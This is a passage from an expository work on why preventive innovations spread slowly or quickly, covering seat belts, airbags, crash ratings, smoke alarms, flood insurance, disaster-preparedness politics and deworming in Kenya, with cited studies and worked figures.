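On these figures, belts sold better than two comfort options and worse than a third. But Ford had an interest in showing that its campaign had worked, and Ronan also reports a lower figure for belts, 11.2 percent. Belts were also far cheaper than an automatic transmission, but they were in short supply. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, testified that suppliers used to making 50 buckles a month suddenly faced orders for 1,000 a day.

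Ronan concludes that belts were "very salable". That seems too strong, since about six in seven Ford buyers turned them down during an expensive campaign, and only 5 to 7 percent of buyers across the industry ordered them. But the same figures don't fit easily with the idea that people won't pay for prevention, because padding outsold everything else on the list.

Ford advertised padding and seat belts together, and both protected people in a crash. Padding cost $16 and belts $9, a price that also appears in the museum's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*. (Ronan elsewhere gives about $30 for an installed pair, so labour may have made belts more expensive.) After buying padding, a driver had nothing more to do, but he had to fasten a belt on every trip, so a buyer could reasonably want one without the other.

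Ronan estimates that Ford's retreat delayed belts by ten years and led to 200,000 additional deaths. He assumes that belts would have saved 20,000 people a year, which was Ford's forecast if every vehicle had belts and everyone wore them. Nash's experience had already shown that such universal use was unlikely.

### From fitting belts to wearing them

In 1959 the Swedish carmaker Volvo introduced the three-point belt, which crosses the chest as well as the lap. It protects better than a lap belt but takes no more effort to fasten, because it has a single buckle. Congress passed a federal car safety law in 1966, and the first standards, which took effect in 1968, required belts in new cars.

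Once manufacturers had to install seat belts, buyers no longer had to decide whether to pay for them, find someone to drill through the car floor or guess whether a buckle would hold, as they had in the 1950s. Ford had put the cost of a belt at about $5 when it installed them itself. But the requirement applied only to manufacturers, and drivers did not have to wear the belts. In the early 1980s, after more than a decade of mandatory installation, federal observers in 19 cities found only about 11 to 14 percent of drivers wearing them.

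New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear seat belts in 1984, and most other states followed within a decade. *The National Occupant Protection Use Survey*, by Polson, Werth and Enriquez, reports that the first national survey, in 1994, found that 58 percent of people wore belts, when 47 states had some kind of belt law. The later figures come from *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), a research note by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for road safety.

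| Year | Belt use |
|---|---|
| Early 1980s | about 11–14% |
| 1994 | 58% |
| 2012 | 86.1% |
| 2016 | 90.1% |
| 2019 | 90.7% |
| 2023 | 91.9% |
| 2025 | 91.3% |

The early counts covered drivers in a few cities, so they aren't strictly comparable with the national surveys. For the 2025 figure, observers looked at 143,212 drivers and front-seat passengers in daylight in early June, immediately after the annual seat belt publicity campaign, which may have raised the result a little. But changes in method could not explain a rise from about one person in seven to nine in ten.

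People who still don't wear seat belts are unusually likely to die in crashes. NHTSA estimates that belts reduce the risk of death in the front seat by 45 percent in cars and 60 percent in light trucks, according to the National Safety Council, a non-profit safety organisation. In 2024, 8.8 percent of front-seat occupants were unbelted. If the missing belt were the only difference between them and other occupants, they would have made up about 15 to 20 percent of daytime front-seat deaths, but they made up 39.7 percent. This implies that they were in potentially fatal crashes about three to four times as often as belted occupants, so the last people to adopt belts are the ones who would gain most from them.

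### How use laws work

Under a state seat belt law, a driver who doesn't buckle up risks a fine, which is more immediate and more likely than a crash. How likely depends on the type of enforcement. A primary law lets police stop a car because someone in it is unbelted, while a secondary law lets them write a ticket for it only after stopping the driver for something else. Police can easily see from the roadside that a shoulder belt isn't being worn, so under a primary law an unbelted driver could realistically get a ticket on any trip.

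Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, took advantage of the fact that states adopted these laws at different dates. They compared the change in deaths in states that adopted a law with the change over the same years in states that didn't, which separated the effect of the laws from improvements in roads, cars and hospitals that were happening everywhere. They found that primary laws reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by 5.9 percent and secondary laws by 4.0 percent between 1983 and 1997.

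Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced that result and extended the data to 2019. They estimated that primary laws reduced deaths by 5 to 9 percent. Before states adopted these laws, their death rates had moved in line with those elsewhere. In one version of the analysis, deaths fell by about 5 percent in the year a law took effect and by almost 9 percent after four years or more. This pattern makes it fairly likely that the laws caused the fall.

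Secondary laws had a smaller estimated effect, 3.8 percent with the older statistical method and close to zero with a newer one that allows the effects of laws to differ across states and years. How much a state gains by moving from secondary to primary enforcement is also unclear. Twenty-one states did so between 1998 and 2019, but Anderson and colleagues' separate estimate of the effect of this change was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Belt use in 2025 was 91.9 percent in states with primary laws and 88.7 percent in the others.

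A law only affects people who start wearing belts because of it, so its 5 to 9 percent reduction is smaller than the 45 percent that NHTSA attributes to the belt itself. Those who obey are probably also more careful drivers than those who don't, so they would have had fewer fatal crashes anyway. This may be one reason Cohen and Einav found that belt use saved fewer lives than NHTSA's figure implied.

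The effect of publicity is harder to measure. Ford's campaign made most car owners aware of its safety package within weeks, but few Ford customers bought belts. Since then, NHTSA and the states have run the Click It or Ticket campaign, which publicizes the fine for not wearing a belt as well as encouraging belt use. Police step up enforcement at the same time, so a rise in belt use during the campaign can't be credited to the advertising alone.

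### Do belted drivers take more risks?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people who feel safer drive less carefully. A belted driver might go faster, or drive in weather that would otherwise have kept him at home. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect. In the worst case, belts would save drivers but lead to more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, whom belts don't protect.

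If seat belt laws make people drive more recklessly, deaths among people outside cars should rise when a state adopts one. Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of such a rise, and neither did Anderson and colleagues in their main analyses, even with 22 more years of data.

When Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight in secondary analyses, three of four versions showed more deaths outside cars after states upgraded to primary enforcement. Another variant was the only one to show an increase after secondary laws. The results depend so much on the method that they are weak evidence for Peltzman's hypothesis, though they don't rule out a small effect.

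Risk compensation could also harm belted drivers, but the estimates of occupant deaths already account for this. Even if the laws made people drive faster, occupant deaths fell by 5 to 9 percent after counting the extra crashes. Risk compensation could therefore explain why belt laws save fewer lives than engineers expected, but it is not a reason to think that primary laws fail to protect drivers.

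### Airbags

Airbags protect drivers without requiring them to do anything, which made them attractive to regulators in the 1970s, when few people wore seat belts. Manufacturers resisted them for most of two decades. GM offered airbags as an option in the mid-1970s and sold only about 10,000 cars with them. The Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring automatic protection in 1981, and the Supreme Court overturned the cancellation two years later.

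In 1984 the Department of Transportation revived the requirement, but said it would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt laws by 1989. Carmakers wanted to avoid airbags, so they lobbied state legislatures to make people wear belts, which helped belt laws spread.

Too few states passed laws that met the conditions, so the requirement stayed. By 1990 Chrysler had made the driver's airbag standard in its American-built cars and was advertising it as a reason to buy them. Congress later required airbags for both front seats in new cars from the 1998 model year. Chrysler's change of mind suggests that the old saying that safety doesn't sell was at least partly wrong, but it doesn't show that airbags would have sold without regulation. Once every manufacturer had to provide some form of automatic protection, a company that installed airbags early could use them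 in its advertising and took less of a risk.

### Crash-test ratings

Before crash ratings, buyers could compare cars' engines on a test drive but had no way to compare how the cars would perform in a crash. Crash tests stage a collision with a dummy in the driver's seat, and ratings let buyers see the results before they choose a car. NHTSA began publishing comparative results in the late 1970s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body, started its own tests in 1995. It is funded by insurers, which have a reason to want safer cars because they pay for crashes.

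The Institute rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its first test, 40 percent of a car's front hit a barrier at 40 miles an hour. The Institute then studied crashes that had killed or badly hurt people in cars rated good, and in 2012 it added a test in which only 25 percent of the front takes the impact. In 2017 it introduced a passenger-side version to make sure manufacturers strengthened both sides of the car.

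Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that these improvements saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. For each test they compared the death rate in cars rated good with the rate in all other rated cars. They then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good cars had stayed where it was at the start:

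lives saved = F × E × (G₁ − G₀) ÷ (1 − E × G₁)

F is the number of deaths in a given year, E is the proportional reduction in the death rate in good cars, and G₀ and G₁ are the shares of good cars at the start and in that year. If 1,000 people died, good cars reduced the death rate by 19 percent, and their share had risen from 20 to 80 percent, the formula gives about 134 lives saved.

The Institute's own researchers produced this estimate, and they attributed every improvement in the ratings to the tests, though some would have happened anyway. Newer cars also tend to have higher ratings, and their owners may drive differently. Schumacher and colleagues reduced these problems by calculating belted and unbelted deaths separately and by leaving out cars without front airbags. They didn't adjust for driver age or car weight, although they note that their figures are close to those of earlier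 studies that did. The true number could be well below 48,000.

The timing of design changes is better evidence that ratings matter. The Institute introduced a side-impact test in 2003, and by the 2012 model year about 90 percent of the vehicles it rated earned a "good" rating. A federal standard that most manufacturers could meet only with side airbags didn't apply to all new cars until 2015. However, the government had proposed that standard in 2004, so manufacturers knew it was coming.

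Roof strength is a clearer case, because the law can't explain why manufacturers made roofs so much stronger than it required. A roof had to withstand at least four times the vehicle's weight to earn a good rating, while one that just met the updated federal standard would have rated only marginal. By 2022, when the Institute dropped the test, nearly all vehicles earned good ratings.

Individual models have changed too. NPR's *Back seats aren't as safe as they should be* reports that the Hyundai Sonata received the lowest rating in a revised front test in 2023 because of probable injuries to a dummy in the back seat. Hyundai has since improved the rear seat. Such changes don't prove that buyers choose cars by their ratings, since manufacturers may redesign a car because they expect to lose customers or simply because they don't want a poor rating in the news.

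### How long a new feature takes to reach the road

Even when every new car has a safety feature, most cars on the road may lack it for years. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) forecasts when 95 percent of registered vehicles will have each of several features. Electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, appeared in 1995 models and became compulsory in new light vehicles in September 2011. The institute expects it to reach 95 percent in 2034, and automatic emergency braking, which appeared in 2006, to do so in 2045, in each case 39 years after the feature was introduced.

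The institute's May 2025 edition, as summarised by the National Safety Council, forecasts that 55 percent of registered vehicles will have automatic emergency braking by 2029. The average passenger vehicle in the United States is now 12.8 years old, about 10 percent older than a decade ago, which may be part of the reason the forecast dates have moved later. An earlier edition forecast that stability control would take 34 years to reach 95 percent of vehicles and side airbags 31, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet.

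Old cars are replaced slowly, which delays the spread of every feature, preventive or not, so these long waits are weak evidence of whether people resist prevention. New models are better evidence, so the table uses the 2024 edition to compare how many new model lines offered each feature, as standard or as an option, nine years after its introduction.

| Feature | First model year | Share of new model lines nine years later |
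|---|---|---|
| Stability control | 1995 | 37% |
| Front crash warning or braking | 2000 | 7% |
| Lane departure warning | 2005 | 34% |
| Automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 39% |
| Adaptive cruise control with lane centring | 2014 | 54% |

Adaptive cruise control with lane centring keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the one ahead. It is partly a safety feature, but it also makes long drives less tiring, and it spread faster than the four features whose main purpose is to prevent crashes. This fits the theory, although the comparison isn't entirely fair because the system arrived later, when many cars already had the cameras and sensors it needed.

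Automatic emergency braking had an eight-year head start on the cruise control, and by the 2023 model year it was standard on 78 percent of new model lines, compared with 23 percent for the cruise control. Most manufacturers had promised the government and the insurers' institute to fit automatic braking, and they largely did so before any law required it. They still objected to the federal rule that followed in 2024, and in January 2025 their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal court to review it (*Petition for Review*, 2025). Critics in Congress and elsewhere complain that such technology makes new cars more expensive, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). Higher prices could slow the spread of safety features if they lead people to keep their old cars longer.

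## Smoke alarms and flood insurance in American homes

Fire and flood threaten many of the same American households. Almost every home now has a smoke alarm, but only about half of the households in high-risk flood areas buy flood insurance. Rogers counted insurance as a preventive innovation too.

### How smoke alarms spread

Few American homes had a smoke alarm in the early 1970s. The share was still below a quarter in 1977, according to the National Fire Protection Association's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*. By 1992 it was 88 percent, according to a survey by the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission, which later paid for a repeat, *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms (SCOA)* (2024).

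| Year | Homes with a smoke alarm | Homes with at least one that works |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | under 25% | No data |
| 1992 | 88% | 73% |
| 2010 | 96% | about 75% |
| 2019–2024 | 99% | 84% (including carbon monoxide alarms) |

The 2010 survey was by telephone, and NIST, the federal standards institute, found evidence that telephone surveys overstate smoke alarm ownership. NIST put actual use at below 92 percent. For the latest survey, interviewers visited 1,060 households in person, though people without alarms may have been less willing to talk to them.

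Even allowing for such errors, smoke alarms spread quickly, going from under a quarter of homes to almost nine in ten in about fifteen years. Hybrid corn spread faster, but seat belts took much longer.

Low prices and battery power probably explain much of the early growth in smoke alarm use. Battery-powered models went on sale in the 1970s, and mass production made them cheap. An owner could screw one to the ceiling in a few minutes without an electrician, and unlike a seat belt, it then required no daily effort.

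Building codes helped too. The NFPA added smoke alarms to its Life Safety Code in 1976 and made them the theme of Fire Prevention Week in 1977, according to Messerschmidt's *Fire Safety in the US since 1980*. States and cities choose whether to adopt such model codes as law. Codes apply mainly to new buildings, which make up a small part of the housing stock even after fifteen years, so they can't account for most of the growth by 1992. Many states and cities also required alarms in existing homes, particularly rented ones. Prices fell while these laws were spreading, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

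Households install carbon monoxide alarms in much the same way as smoke alarms, and the alarms warn of a poisonous gas that people can't smell. Yet about thirty years after they went on sale, only 55 percent of households reported having one. In the CPSC survey, 90 percent of households called a smoke alarm "extremely necessary", but only 66 percent said the same of a carbon monoxide alarm, and 61 percent knew little or nothing about carbon monoxide alarms. A third of the households without a carbon monoxide alarm said their home hadn't come with one.

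Smoke alarms and carbon monoxide alarms are both preventive, but smoke alarms spread much faster. The comparison is imperfect because homes that burn no fuel have less need of a carbon monoxide alarm. Still, familiarity with the danger and the habits of builders and landlords seem to have mattered more than whether the device was preventive.

### Alarms that don't work

An alarm is useful only if it still works when a fire starts, possibly decades after someone installed it. In the latest survey, 15 percent of households had alarms but none that worked, while only 1 percent had no alarm. Of the 1,314 alarms that interviewers tested, 79 percent worked at once, 13 percent needed a battery, and 9 percent were beyond repair.

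A third of households with smoke alarms never test them, and only 7 percent test them at least once a month, as experts generally recommend. Among households that believed all their alarms worked, one in six had at least one that didn't.

About a quarter of owners who never tested their smoke alarms said this was because cooking sets them off, which is a fairly good reason because it shows that the alarm works. But false alarms also annoy people. More than half of the smoke alarms nearest the kitchen were within ten feet of the stove, which is closer than experts advise. Among the 85 households that thought some of their smoke alarms weren't working, 27 percent had deliberately disabled them.

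Upkeep has improved less than ownership. Among homes where interviewers tested alarms, the share with a working one rose only from 80 to 85 percent between the two CPSC surveys. Manufacturers have sold alarms that run for ten years without a battery change since 1995, according to a CPSC safety warning, but 54 percent of the alarms in the latest survey still depended on a replaceable battery.

Working alarms reduce the risk of dying in a home fire by 60 percent, and more than half of the people who die in home fires are in homes without one, according to NFPA figures in Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024). The 16 percent of homes without a working alarm would account for only about a third of the deaths if they were otherwise like the rest, so their occupants probably face other dangers too, as drivers who don't wear seat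 belts do. Alarms may also save more lives than the 60 percent figure suggests, by waking people in time to put out fires that are never reported to the fire department.

### The federal flood program

When Hurricane Betsy struck in 1965, its victims had been unable to buy flood insurance because private insurers were unwilling to offer it (Michel-Kerjan, 2010). The government therefore set up the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968. Private companies sell most of its policies, but the government sets the price and bears the risk.

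The program defines high-risk areas as places with at least a 1 in 100 chance of flooding each year, which amounts to at least a 26 percent chance over a thirty-year mortgage. In the early 2000s, fire departments received reports of about 330,000 residential fires a year, or roughly one for every 330 households. A home in a high-risk flood area is therefore about three times as likely to flood in a given year as an average home is to have a reported fire, though fires kill more people.

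Even so, only about half of the people in these areas buy flood insurance, according to Resources' *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance*. When Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005, 40 percent of residents in Orleans Parish had it. More recent estimates suggest that over two-thirds of flood-exposed properties are uninsured. That figure probably includes many homes outside the official high-risk areas, so it doesn't show that take-up has fallen. The number of policies did fall, from 5.7 million in 2009 to 5.35 million in 2014.

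The government has used subsidies and requirements to get more people to buy flood insurance. Owners of houses built before the program mapped their area's flood risk have traditionally paid reduced rates, which Congress began phasing out in 2012. Owners of newer houses pay the expected cost of damage plus 30 to 40 percent for running the program.

It is unclear how much price affects whether households buy flood insurance. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance* (2014), which covers 153 counties in Georgia over three decades, finds that price has a fairly small effect on take-up. Collier et al. find a strong response among a group of vulnerable policyholders whose subsidies the government cut. Both could be right, since a household may respond more to a change in its own bill than to differences in price across counties.

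Homeowners in high-risk areas must also buy flood insurance if they have a federally backed mortgage, but enforcement is weak. Lenders ask for proof of insurance when they issue the loan and may never check that the owner renews it. They often sell the loan to a bank in a drier part of the country, where people think less about floods. After a flood in northern Vermont in 1998, the government found that 84 percent of affected homeowners in flood-prone areas had no flood insurance, including many who were legally required to buy it.

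### How long households keep their policies

A flood policy lasts one year, so the owner must decide each year whether to renew it. *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) uses records of the program's entire portfolio from 2001 to 2009 to track how many of each year's new policies were still in force later.

| Years since purchase | Bought in 2001 | Bought in 2004 | Bought in 2006 |
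|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 78% | 73% |
| 2 | 49% | 65% | 59% |
| 3 | 39% | 55% | 48% |
| 5 | 29% | 38% | No data |
| 8 | 20% | No data | No data |

Half of new policyholders no longer had their flood insurance policies after two to four years. A federal advertising campaign that began in 2004 may partly explain why people kept their policies somewhat longer in the middle of the decade.

A policy also ends when the owner moves, but that explains only part of the loss. In national surveys from the same years, about 16 percent of people said they had lived somewhere else a year earlier. If moving were the only cause, about 84 percent of policies would have remained in force after the first year, but only 73 percent of those bought in 2001 did. Moving probably explains even less of the loss than these figures suggest, because the 16 percent includes renters, who move more often than homeowners.

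Policies in high-risk areas lapsed about as quickly as those elsewhere. This is surprising, since owners in high-risk areas face more danger and many are legally required to insure. However, data in *Resources* on all single-family policies in force in 2012 suggest that policies in high-risk areas last longer. Half of the policies bought that year were in high-risk areas, compared with about 72 percent of those more than ten years old.

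The two findings could both be true. A count of current policies includes customers who joined long before 2001, whereas Michel-Kerjan and colleagues followed only new buyers, for at most eight years. The requirement may keep some owners insured for a long time even though it fails to keep many new buyers. This difference also explains how nearly 30 percent of the policies in force in 2012 could be more than six years old when most new buyers leave much sooner.

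### What floods and quiet years teach

After Katrina and two other destructive hurricanes in 2005, the number of flood insurance policies rose by 14.3 percent in 2006, at least three times the growth in a normal year. More than half of the 1.3 million policies sold that year lapsed within three years. But a single famous disaster can't show how floods usually affect demand, because other things may have changed at the same time.

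Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, examined large regional floods across the country. He counted floods for which the president had declared a disaster between 1990 and 2007, and used records of federal repair money to identify which communities each one had hit. He then estimated this equation:

ln(take-up) = Σ β_τ W_τ + community effect + state-by-year effect + error

Take-up is the number of flood policies per person in a community in a given year. W_τ equals 1 if a flood hit the community τ years earlier (a negative τ means the flood is still to come), and β_τ measures how much take-up differs from its level in the year before the flood. The community effect accounts for lasting differences between communities, such as a nearby river, and the state-by-year effect accounts for statewide changes, such as a recession. The remaining differences in flooding depend mostly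 on chance, since nobody can choose which towns flood in a particular year.

Flood insurance take-up showed no trend before a flood. It rose by 8 percent in the year of the flood, peaked at 9 percent above the starting level a year later, and then declined. After nine years it was no longer statistically distinguishable from the starting level. A second flood in the same place produced the same rise and fall. Price can't explain the pattern, because the insurance program doesn't raise a household's premium after a flood.

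These are relative changes, and even at its peak, the effect of a flood closes only a small part of the gap in coverage. For example, a town with 1,000 policies and another 1,000 uninsured homes in its flood zone would gain about 90 policies.

People also responded to floods they saw on television. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, take-up rose by about a third as much as in the flooded one, and the effect lasted six years. The increase was the same whether or not the two places had similar flood histories. Viewers therefore seem to have reacted to the news without considering how relevant it was to their own risk.

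Demand for flood insurance rises after a visible disaster and falls with each quiet year. Both give people some information about their risk, but a dry year is very weak evidence. Suppose an owner thinks her house is equally likely to have an annual flood risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. After a flood, she should think the higher risk is twice as likely as the lower one. Ten dry years should reduce the probability she gives the higher risk only from 50% to about 49%, and it would take 138 dry years to cancel the effect of one flood. An owner who drops her policy after three dry years has therefore learned almost nothing new about the danger.

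Gallagher tested whether people could be learning correctly from the whole record by simulating residents who used fifty years of local flood history. The simulation didn't match actual insurance purchases. A model in which people give recent floods more weight fits better. They may forget older floods, or they may have moved to the area recently and know only the years they have lived there. The evidence on newcomers is mixed. Take-up fell back faster in towns with growing populations, but counties where many people had moved in didn't differ significantly from the others.

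A household's own claims had a less consistent effect. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found that people who made a small claim in their first year kept their policies longer than those who made none, perhaps because they had seen the insurance pay. Those who claimed more than three-quarters of their coverage kept theirs for less time. Some had probably moved out of a ruined house, and others may have thought another flood unlikely so soon after the last.

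Dropping a policy can also be reasonable. Many premiums are well above the expected damage, and some families can't spare several hundred dollars a year. Owners may also expect federal aid to cover part of their losses, which gives them less reason to insure. After Katrina, Congress provided $88.4 billion in relief, more than private insurers' payments for wind claims and the federal program's payments for flood claims combined.

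### One decision or many

A family that stops thinking about floods may stop paying for its insurance and lose it, but a family that stops thinking about fire still has its smoke alarm, at least until the battery runs out. Years without a disaster therefore reduce flood coverage more than the use of smoke alarms, even if people forget both dangers at the same rate.

The two products also differ in price. A basic alarm is a one-time purchase of tens of dollars, while the average flood premium was $593 a year in 2010. Price must explain some of the gap in adoption, but the comparison can't separate its effect from the effect of yearly renewal.

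The comparison shows that a preventive purpose alone doesn't make an innovation spread slowly. Both products guard against an event that most buyers won't experience in any given year. Flood insurance did worse even though its benefit is more visible, since it pays out after a flood.

Michel-Kerjan and colleagues propose flood policies that last three, five or ten years and stay with the property when the owner changes. Gallagher suggests multi-year contracts or automatic renewal to keep demand as high as it is just after a flood. Either change would make flood insurance more like a smoke alarm, because owners would have to decide less often. But owners might not want a longer commitment, and automatic renewal wouldn't help those who cancel because they can't afford the premium.

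### Do voters reward preparedness?

Politicians, who need votes, also choose between preventing disasters and paying for them afterwards. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in some 3,100 American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. It separated relief (mostly direct payments to people such as farmers who had lost crops) from preparedness (such as flood protection and firefighter training). The analysis controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings between elections.

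The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but spending on preparedness had no effect on its vote, on average. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparedness spending prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. If that is roughly right, voters give presidents a reason to neglect some of their most valuable spending options.

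The $15 estimate is uncertain because it comes from comparing counties over time rather than from an experiment. If the government tends to send preparedness money to places that have just had a disaster, damage there would probably have fallen anyway, and the estimate would be too high. But preparedness would still pay for itself unless the estimate were more than fifteen times too high.

Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters don't reward spending on prevention. Relief goes to individuals, who know they received it, while a flood wall protects everyone in the area. The benefits of a wall may come after the president who funded it has left office. And voters can't see how much damage a storm would have done without it.

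Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do value disaster prevention. In their large national surveys, most Americans wanted more spent on it, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents also preferred hypothetical candidates who supported prevention to those who supported relief, and many mentioned prevention without being prompted. In real elections, ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

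In an earlier survey by Bechtel and Mannino, the median respondent gave 48 percent of a $100 million budget to preparedness and the rest to relief, a much larger share for preparedness than it receives in practice. Personal experience seems to have made little difference, since people in places prone to fires or hurricanes were no more willing than others to pay for preparedness.

These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's. People read about a prevention policy in a survey question or ballot measure before giving their opinion of it. In a presidential election, voters can reward spending on flood protection only if they already know that their county received it, and most probably don't. Gilens and colleagues think this lack of information may explain why voters don't reward such spending. They cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared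 more about relief than prevention. Politicians who believe this have little reason to publicize their work on prevention, so voters are even less likely to hear about it.

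## Deworming drugs and bed nets in Kenya

Economists in western Kenya could measure how much price alone matters, because they chose at random which families would pay for a preventive product and which would get it free. Comparing smoke alarms with flood insurance can't show this, because the two differ in too many other ways. The economists studied pills that kill intestinal worms and insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect sleepers from the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

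Deworming is only partly preventive, since the pills kill worms a child already has. But most infections are light and often cause no symptoms. Heavier ones can lead to anaemia and stunted growth, so parents who give the pills to a seemingly healthy child do so mainly to prevent later harm. The pills also protect other people, because worms spread through soil and water that infected people have contaminated.

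### The school deworming program

The Dutch charity ICS Africa and the Kenyan Ministry of Health ran a deworming program in 75 primary schools in Busia, a poor farming district. The schools had more than 30,000 pupils, over 90 percent of whom had worms, according to Kremer and Miguel's *The Illusion of Sustainability* (2007).

ICS could not start everywhere at once, so it divided the schools into three groups of 25. Pupils in the first group could take free pills at school from 1998, those in the second from 1999 and those in the third from 2001. To form the groups, staff sorted the schools by area and by what other aid they received, listed them alphabetically and put every third school in the same group. This wasn't strictly random, but the alphabetical order is unlikely to have been related to worm infection.

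In an earlier paper on the same program, the two economists found that infections fell and school attendance rose among treated pupils, their untreated classmates and children at neighbouring schools. They estimated that three-quarters of the benefit went to people other than the treated child, so the child's family received only about a quarter of it.

### What a small fee did

ICS normally asks communities to pay part of the cost of its projects, so that the projects can last without outside money. In 2001 a computer picked 25 of the 50 schools in the first two groups to start charging for the pills. The fee for most families was 30 shillings ($0.40). Where many people had schistosomiasis, a worm disease caught from fresh water, pupils needed a second drug, and the fee was 100 shillings ($1.30) per family. The fees averaged about 30 cents a child, a fifth of what the treatment cost the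 program.

Take-up of deworming drugs was 75 percent among households at schools that provided them for free and 19 percent at schools that charged. Kremer and Miguel call this an 80 percent reduction, though a drop from 75 to 19 percent is a reduction of about 75 percent. After adjusting for differences between households, they estimate that the fee reduced take-up by 58 percentage points.

The exact size of the fee hardly affected take-up. A family with four children at the school paid half as much per child as a family with two, but the lower price made no measurable difference. The test is rough, since large families may differ from small ones in other ways.

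Charging can appeal to a manager with a fixed budget because it lets the program treat slightly more pupils, but it costs families more than it saves the program. Each treated pupil cost the program $1.478 when the pills were free and $1.374 when families paid, so $1,000 would treat 677 pupils free or 728 with fees. Families would have to pay $218 in total to add those 51 pupils, or $4.26 for each one, almost three times what it costs to treat another pupil free. Infected pupils were no more likely to pay, so the fee didn't target the pills to the neediest either.

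### Lessons and promises

The program also taught pupils to wash their hands, wear shoes and stay out of infected water. Two teachers from each school spent a day in training, and a team from ICS gave lectures several times a year. The lessons cost at least $0.44 per pupil a year, nearly as much as a program in Tanzania spent on buying and delivering the drugs. After a year, Kremer and Miguel compared the first group of schools with the second, which had not yet started the program.

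| | Schools with lessons | Schools without |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who were clean | 59% | 60% |
| Pupils wearing shoes | 24% | 26% |
| Days of contact with fresh water in the past week | 2.4 | 2.2 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Pupils who took the pills might have ignored the lessons because they felt protected, but older girls, who weren't given the pills for fear that one of the drugs could cause birth defects, behaved no differently. Shoes also cost money, so a child who has learned why to wear them may still go without.

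Asking pupils to commit to taking the pills did not detectably raise take-up either. Some psychologists have found that people who say they will do something, such as give blood, become more likely to do it. Interviewers therefore asked a random sample of pupils whether they would come to school on treatment day and whether staff should bring pills for them, and 98 percent said yes to both questions. In a sample of 3,164 pupils, those who had been asked were 1.4 percentage points less likely to take the pills than the others. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 5.5 points to an increase of about 2.7, which rules out a large benefit.

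A later study of bed nets in Kenya had the same result. According to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials of anti-poverty programs, 92 percent of the people asked agreed to buy a net, but asking had no effect on how many people bought one.

### Parents whose friends had tried the drugs

Kremer and Miguel examined whether deworming spread the way hybrid corn had in Iowa, where neighbours persuaded farmers to plant it. In 2001, interviewers asked 1,678 parents from the second and third groups of schools to name the friends and relatives they talked to most. The average parent named about ten people with children in primary school, about two of whom had children at another school that had started treatment early, in 1998 or 1999.

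Parents with many friends may differ from those with few, so the analysis compared parents who had the same number of contacts at schools in the program. Among these parents, whether a contact's school had started the program early or late was close to random.

Each additional contact at an early school reduced the chance that a parent's children took the drugs by 3.1 percentage points. The estimate isn't very precise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 5.8 points. It also shrinks by more than a third and is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for the number of early-school pupils living nearby. But children were also less likely to take the drugs if their parents' contacts knew more people at early schools, so the result doesn't depend on a single measure.

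Very little of the effect can be due to these parents needing the drugs less because their friends' children were no longer spreading worms. One more contact at an early school reduced the rate of moderate or heavy infection by only 0.3 percentage points. Even if getting rid of an infection made a child 50 percentage points less likely to take the drugs, that would account for only 0.15 of the 3.1 points.

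Parents seem instead to have learned that the drugs did less for their own children than they had hoped. Twelve percent of parents called the drugs "not effective", and each contact at an early school raised that share by 1.7 percentage points. Contacts did not affect whether parents thought the drugs had side effects.

Educated parents had the most faith in the drugs at first. But among those in the third group who had finished primary school, the share who called the drugs "very effective" fell from 59 percent before treatment began at their school to 45 percent several months after. The drugs do kill worms, so Kremer and Miguel suspect that parents lost faith when their children became infected again.

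### How learning from others can slow adoption

Kremer and Miguel model a parent who starts with a belief about how much the drug will help and revises it as reports arrive from other people. In a simplified form, the parent's belief after N reports is

belief = (k × starting belief + N × average report) ÷ (k + N)

Here k measures how firmly the parent holds the starting belief. If k is 4, that belief counts for as much as four reports.

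Suppose a treatment produces benefits worth $4, of which $1 goes to the treated child's family. Walking to school to give consent and a day of stomach ache cost the family the equivalent of $2. A mother sees that children at a treated school are doing well and credits the whole $4 to each child's own pill, though much of it comes from the pills other children took. With k at 4, she lowers her estimate to $2.50 after four reports from treated families, $2 after eight and $1.75 after twelve. From the ninth report on, her estimate is below the family's cost, so she has reason to refuse, even though the treatment's total benefit is twice its cost.

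With enough reports from others, a person's estimate of a product's private benefit approaches the true value. Learning from others therefore speeds adoption when a product does more for the adopter than people expect, and slows it when the product does less. If most of the benefits go to neighbours, the product is likely to disappoint adopters who had hoped to get all the benefits themselves.

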